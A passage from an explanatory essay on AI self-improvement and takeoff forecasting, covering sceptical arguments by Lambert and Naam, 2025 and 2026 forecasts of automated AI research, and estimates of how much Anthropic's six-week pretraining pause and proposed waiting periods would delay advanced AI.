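| 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 6% |
| 1 | 4 | 2.12 | 1.39 | 39% |
| 2 | 8 | 2.24 | 1.75 | 27% |
| 3 | 16 | 2.38 | 2.07 | 18% |
| 6 | 128 | 2.83 | 2.77 | 8% |
| 12 | 8,192 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6% |

Overall efficiency doubles in the first three months, but it grows only fourfold over the whole first year and twofold over the second. Extending the trend from the first three months would have predicted an 18-fold gain in the first year. By month 12, the first part uses almost no compute, so even a further millionfold improvement to it would have no noticeable effect on overall efficiency.

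A spurt may still lead to a takeoff. If the better models can also improve the second part of the work, another spurt begins, and several spurts in quick succession would look much like steady acceleration. We can't tell a single spurt from the start of a takeoff after only a few months of fast progress. It would help to know which parts of the work AI still can't improve, and how much compute they use.

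### The case against a fast takeoff

Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects in March 2026 that self-improvement can run away only if AI can keep building better AI, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency as it goes. He thinks friction undermines all three conditions.

Lambert's first example is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can improve a single score, such as how well a model predicts text, but a better score doesn't always make a model more useful. The best human researchers make many ideas work together in one model. In post-training, he estimates that over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in achieving that gain without making the model worse at something else.

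He also cites what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake", the idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. The passage he quotes supports this with patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. That is weak evidence about AI, since the number of patents depends on law and business habits as well as on how hard inventing is. His examples from training models are more convincing.

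Lambert's argument applies even if chips are plentiful. If extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, buying more chips to run them will do little to restore the acceleration.

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and is superhuman at some narrow tasks, but he thinks that real research is much harder than benchmarks and that impressive statistics about AI's work overstate the actual progress that results.

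Naam adds that developers have needed exponentially more chips and other resources just to maintain the present pace, because ideas get harder to find. AI's growing contribution may therefore be only enough to prevent a slowdown. If he is right, AI working with a fixed stock of chips would have to make up for all of that growth in resources before it could speed up progress.

He cites Cunningham and colleagues' model for his estimate, but their main calculation suggests a smaller shortfall. It gives a 9% gain per index point, against the 15% needed, so the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. With the 2% to 4% gain implied by Anthropic's use of compute, it would have to be roughly four to eight times stronger. Much of the difference between these figures depends on whether one trusts what employees say or how companies spend.

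Naam's claim in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration has become harder to defend since METR's findings at Anthropic in November. Those findings don't refute his main argument, because a self-improvement loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to keep accelerating it. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, so even if he is right about takeoff, very capable AI could arrive soon.

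### What forecasters expected in 2025

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on general questions, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. Tripling meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

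The two groups nearly agreed when they imagined AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. Neither group thought that beating people at day-long tasks would mean much, since many expected AI to do that by 2027. Both thought faster growth in physical compute was unlikely and expected any acceleration to come mainly from post-training.

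Just over a year later, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This doesn't settle the 2025 question, because it concerns one company, a benchmark index and a different baseline. A two-year period that ends before 2029 also has to begin about now. If progress is now twice as fast as the baseline and speeds up steadily, it has to reach four times the baseline by the end of 2028 to average three times over the period. Still, the superforecasters' 8% now looks too low. They probably underestimated how soon AI would become useful to researchers, even if they were right about the later stages.

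Specialists were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### The case for an explosion in 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. For much of 2026, progress seemed slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to 75%. They also expected training compute and staff to grow more slowly, which would delay the takeoff further.

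Kokotajlo's median forecast for when an AI company would rather keep AI than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, the group's timelines had shortened only slightly (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

METR's report changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues much more. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) combines METR's estimate that progress is twice as fast with its guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. Together these imply that AI alone makes progress $2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$ times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* had placed five months later. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November.

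All of these forecasters now think that AI will probably take over AI research during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. More precisely, a company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They reached these dates in several ways:

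| Method | When AI takes over AI research |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rising productivity gain from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
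| Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Mowshowitz also reads METR's report as a sign that full self-improvement could be less than a year away, and he sees no clear bottleneck that would prevent it. But he notes that the material Anthropic removed included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to compute.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use data from Anthropic and some use the same employees' estimates. The earliest date comes from a model in which the present situation was very unlikely, and it relies on the few runs that matched that situation. When Lifland and colleagues also required those runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted date moved later.

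Most of the trends behind these forecasts come from a period when chips and AI's abilities were growing together, so extending them for another year assumes that developers will keep getting the compute they need. That is probably safe for total compute in 2027, since developers have already ordered many of the chips. It is less safe to assume that the need to run experiments won't hold back a much larger AI workforce. If Tadepalli is right that AI's direct help makes research only about 1.4 times as fast, and that extra experimental compute supplies much of the rest of the speedup, the trends could continue as long as the supply of chips kept growing, but a takeoff with a fixed stock of chips would look less likely.

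The disagreement with the sceptics is smaller than the dates make it seem. AI could take over research in 2027 through the present combination of better models and more chips. Lambert and Naam could still be right that progress would then stop accelerating, particularly if the developer had to rely on the chips it already had.

### Why a six-week pause may cost only a few days

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and longest round of learning from data.) Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more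 than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even doubling it would give less than a week.

The effect is small because Anthropic paused only one use of compute. Its researchers, human and AI, can keep looking for better methods, running experiments and post-training existing models. They may also be able to use chips the pretraining run would have occupied. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a run that starts six weeks late starts with methods about 13% more efficient, which makes up for some of the lost time. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from a better model.

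Amodei also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland's estimates show why a repeated wait has a larger effect than a single delay:

| Measure | Delay to AI that can do all AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
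| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is less than the sum of the waits because researchers can keep using the best AI model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

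These figures come from the same model that failed to predict the acceleration at Anthropic, so there is little reason to trust the exact number of days. The comparison between the measures is probably more reliable. The estimates also cover only the delay, but a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could slow its progress further. The delay could also improve security and alignment, its main purpose, without changing timelines at all.

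OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different limit on pretraining. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would help, but less than other proposals (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Developers could game the measure, and Pachocki notes that it misses progress made outside pretraining.

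Lifland favours caps on the compute that companies use for AI research and development. A cap on the total would let a developer choose how to divide its compute among experiments, training and running AI researchers, but the developer couldn't get around the cap by moving chips between those uses. How much the cap slowed progress would depend on how well the developer's AI researchers could make up for having less compute.
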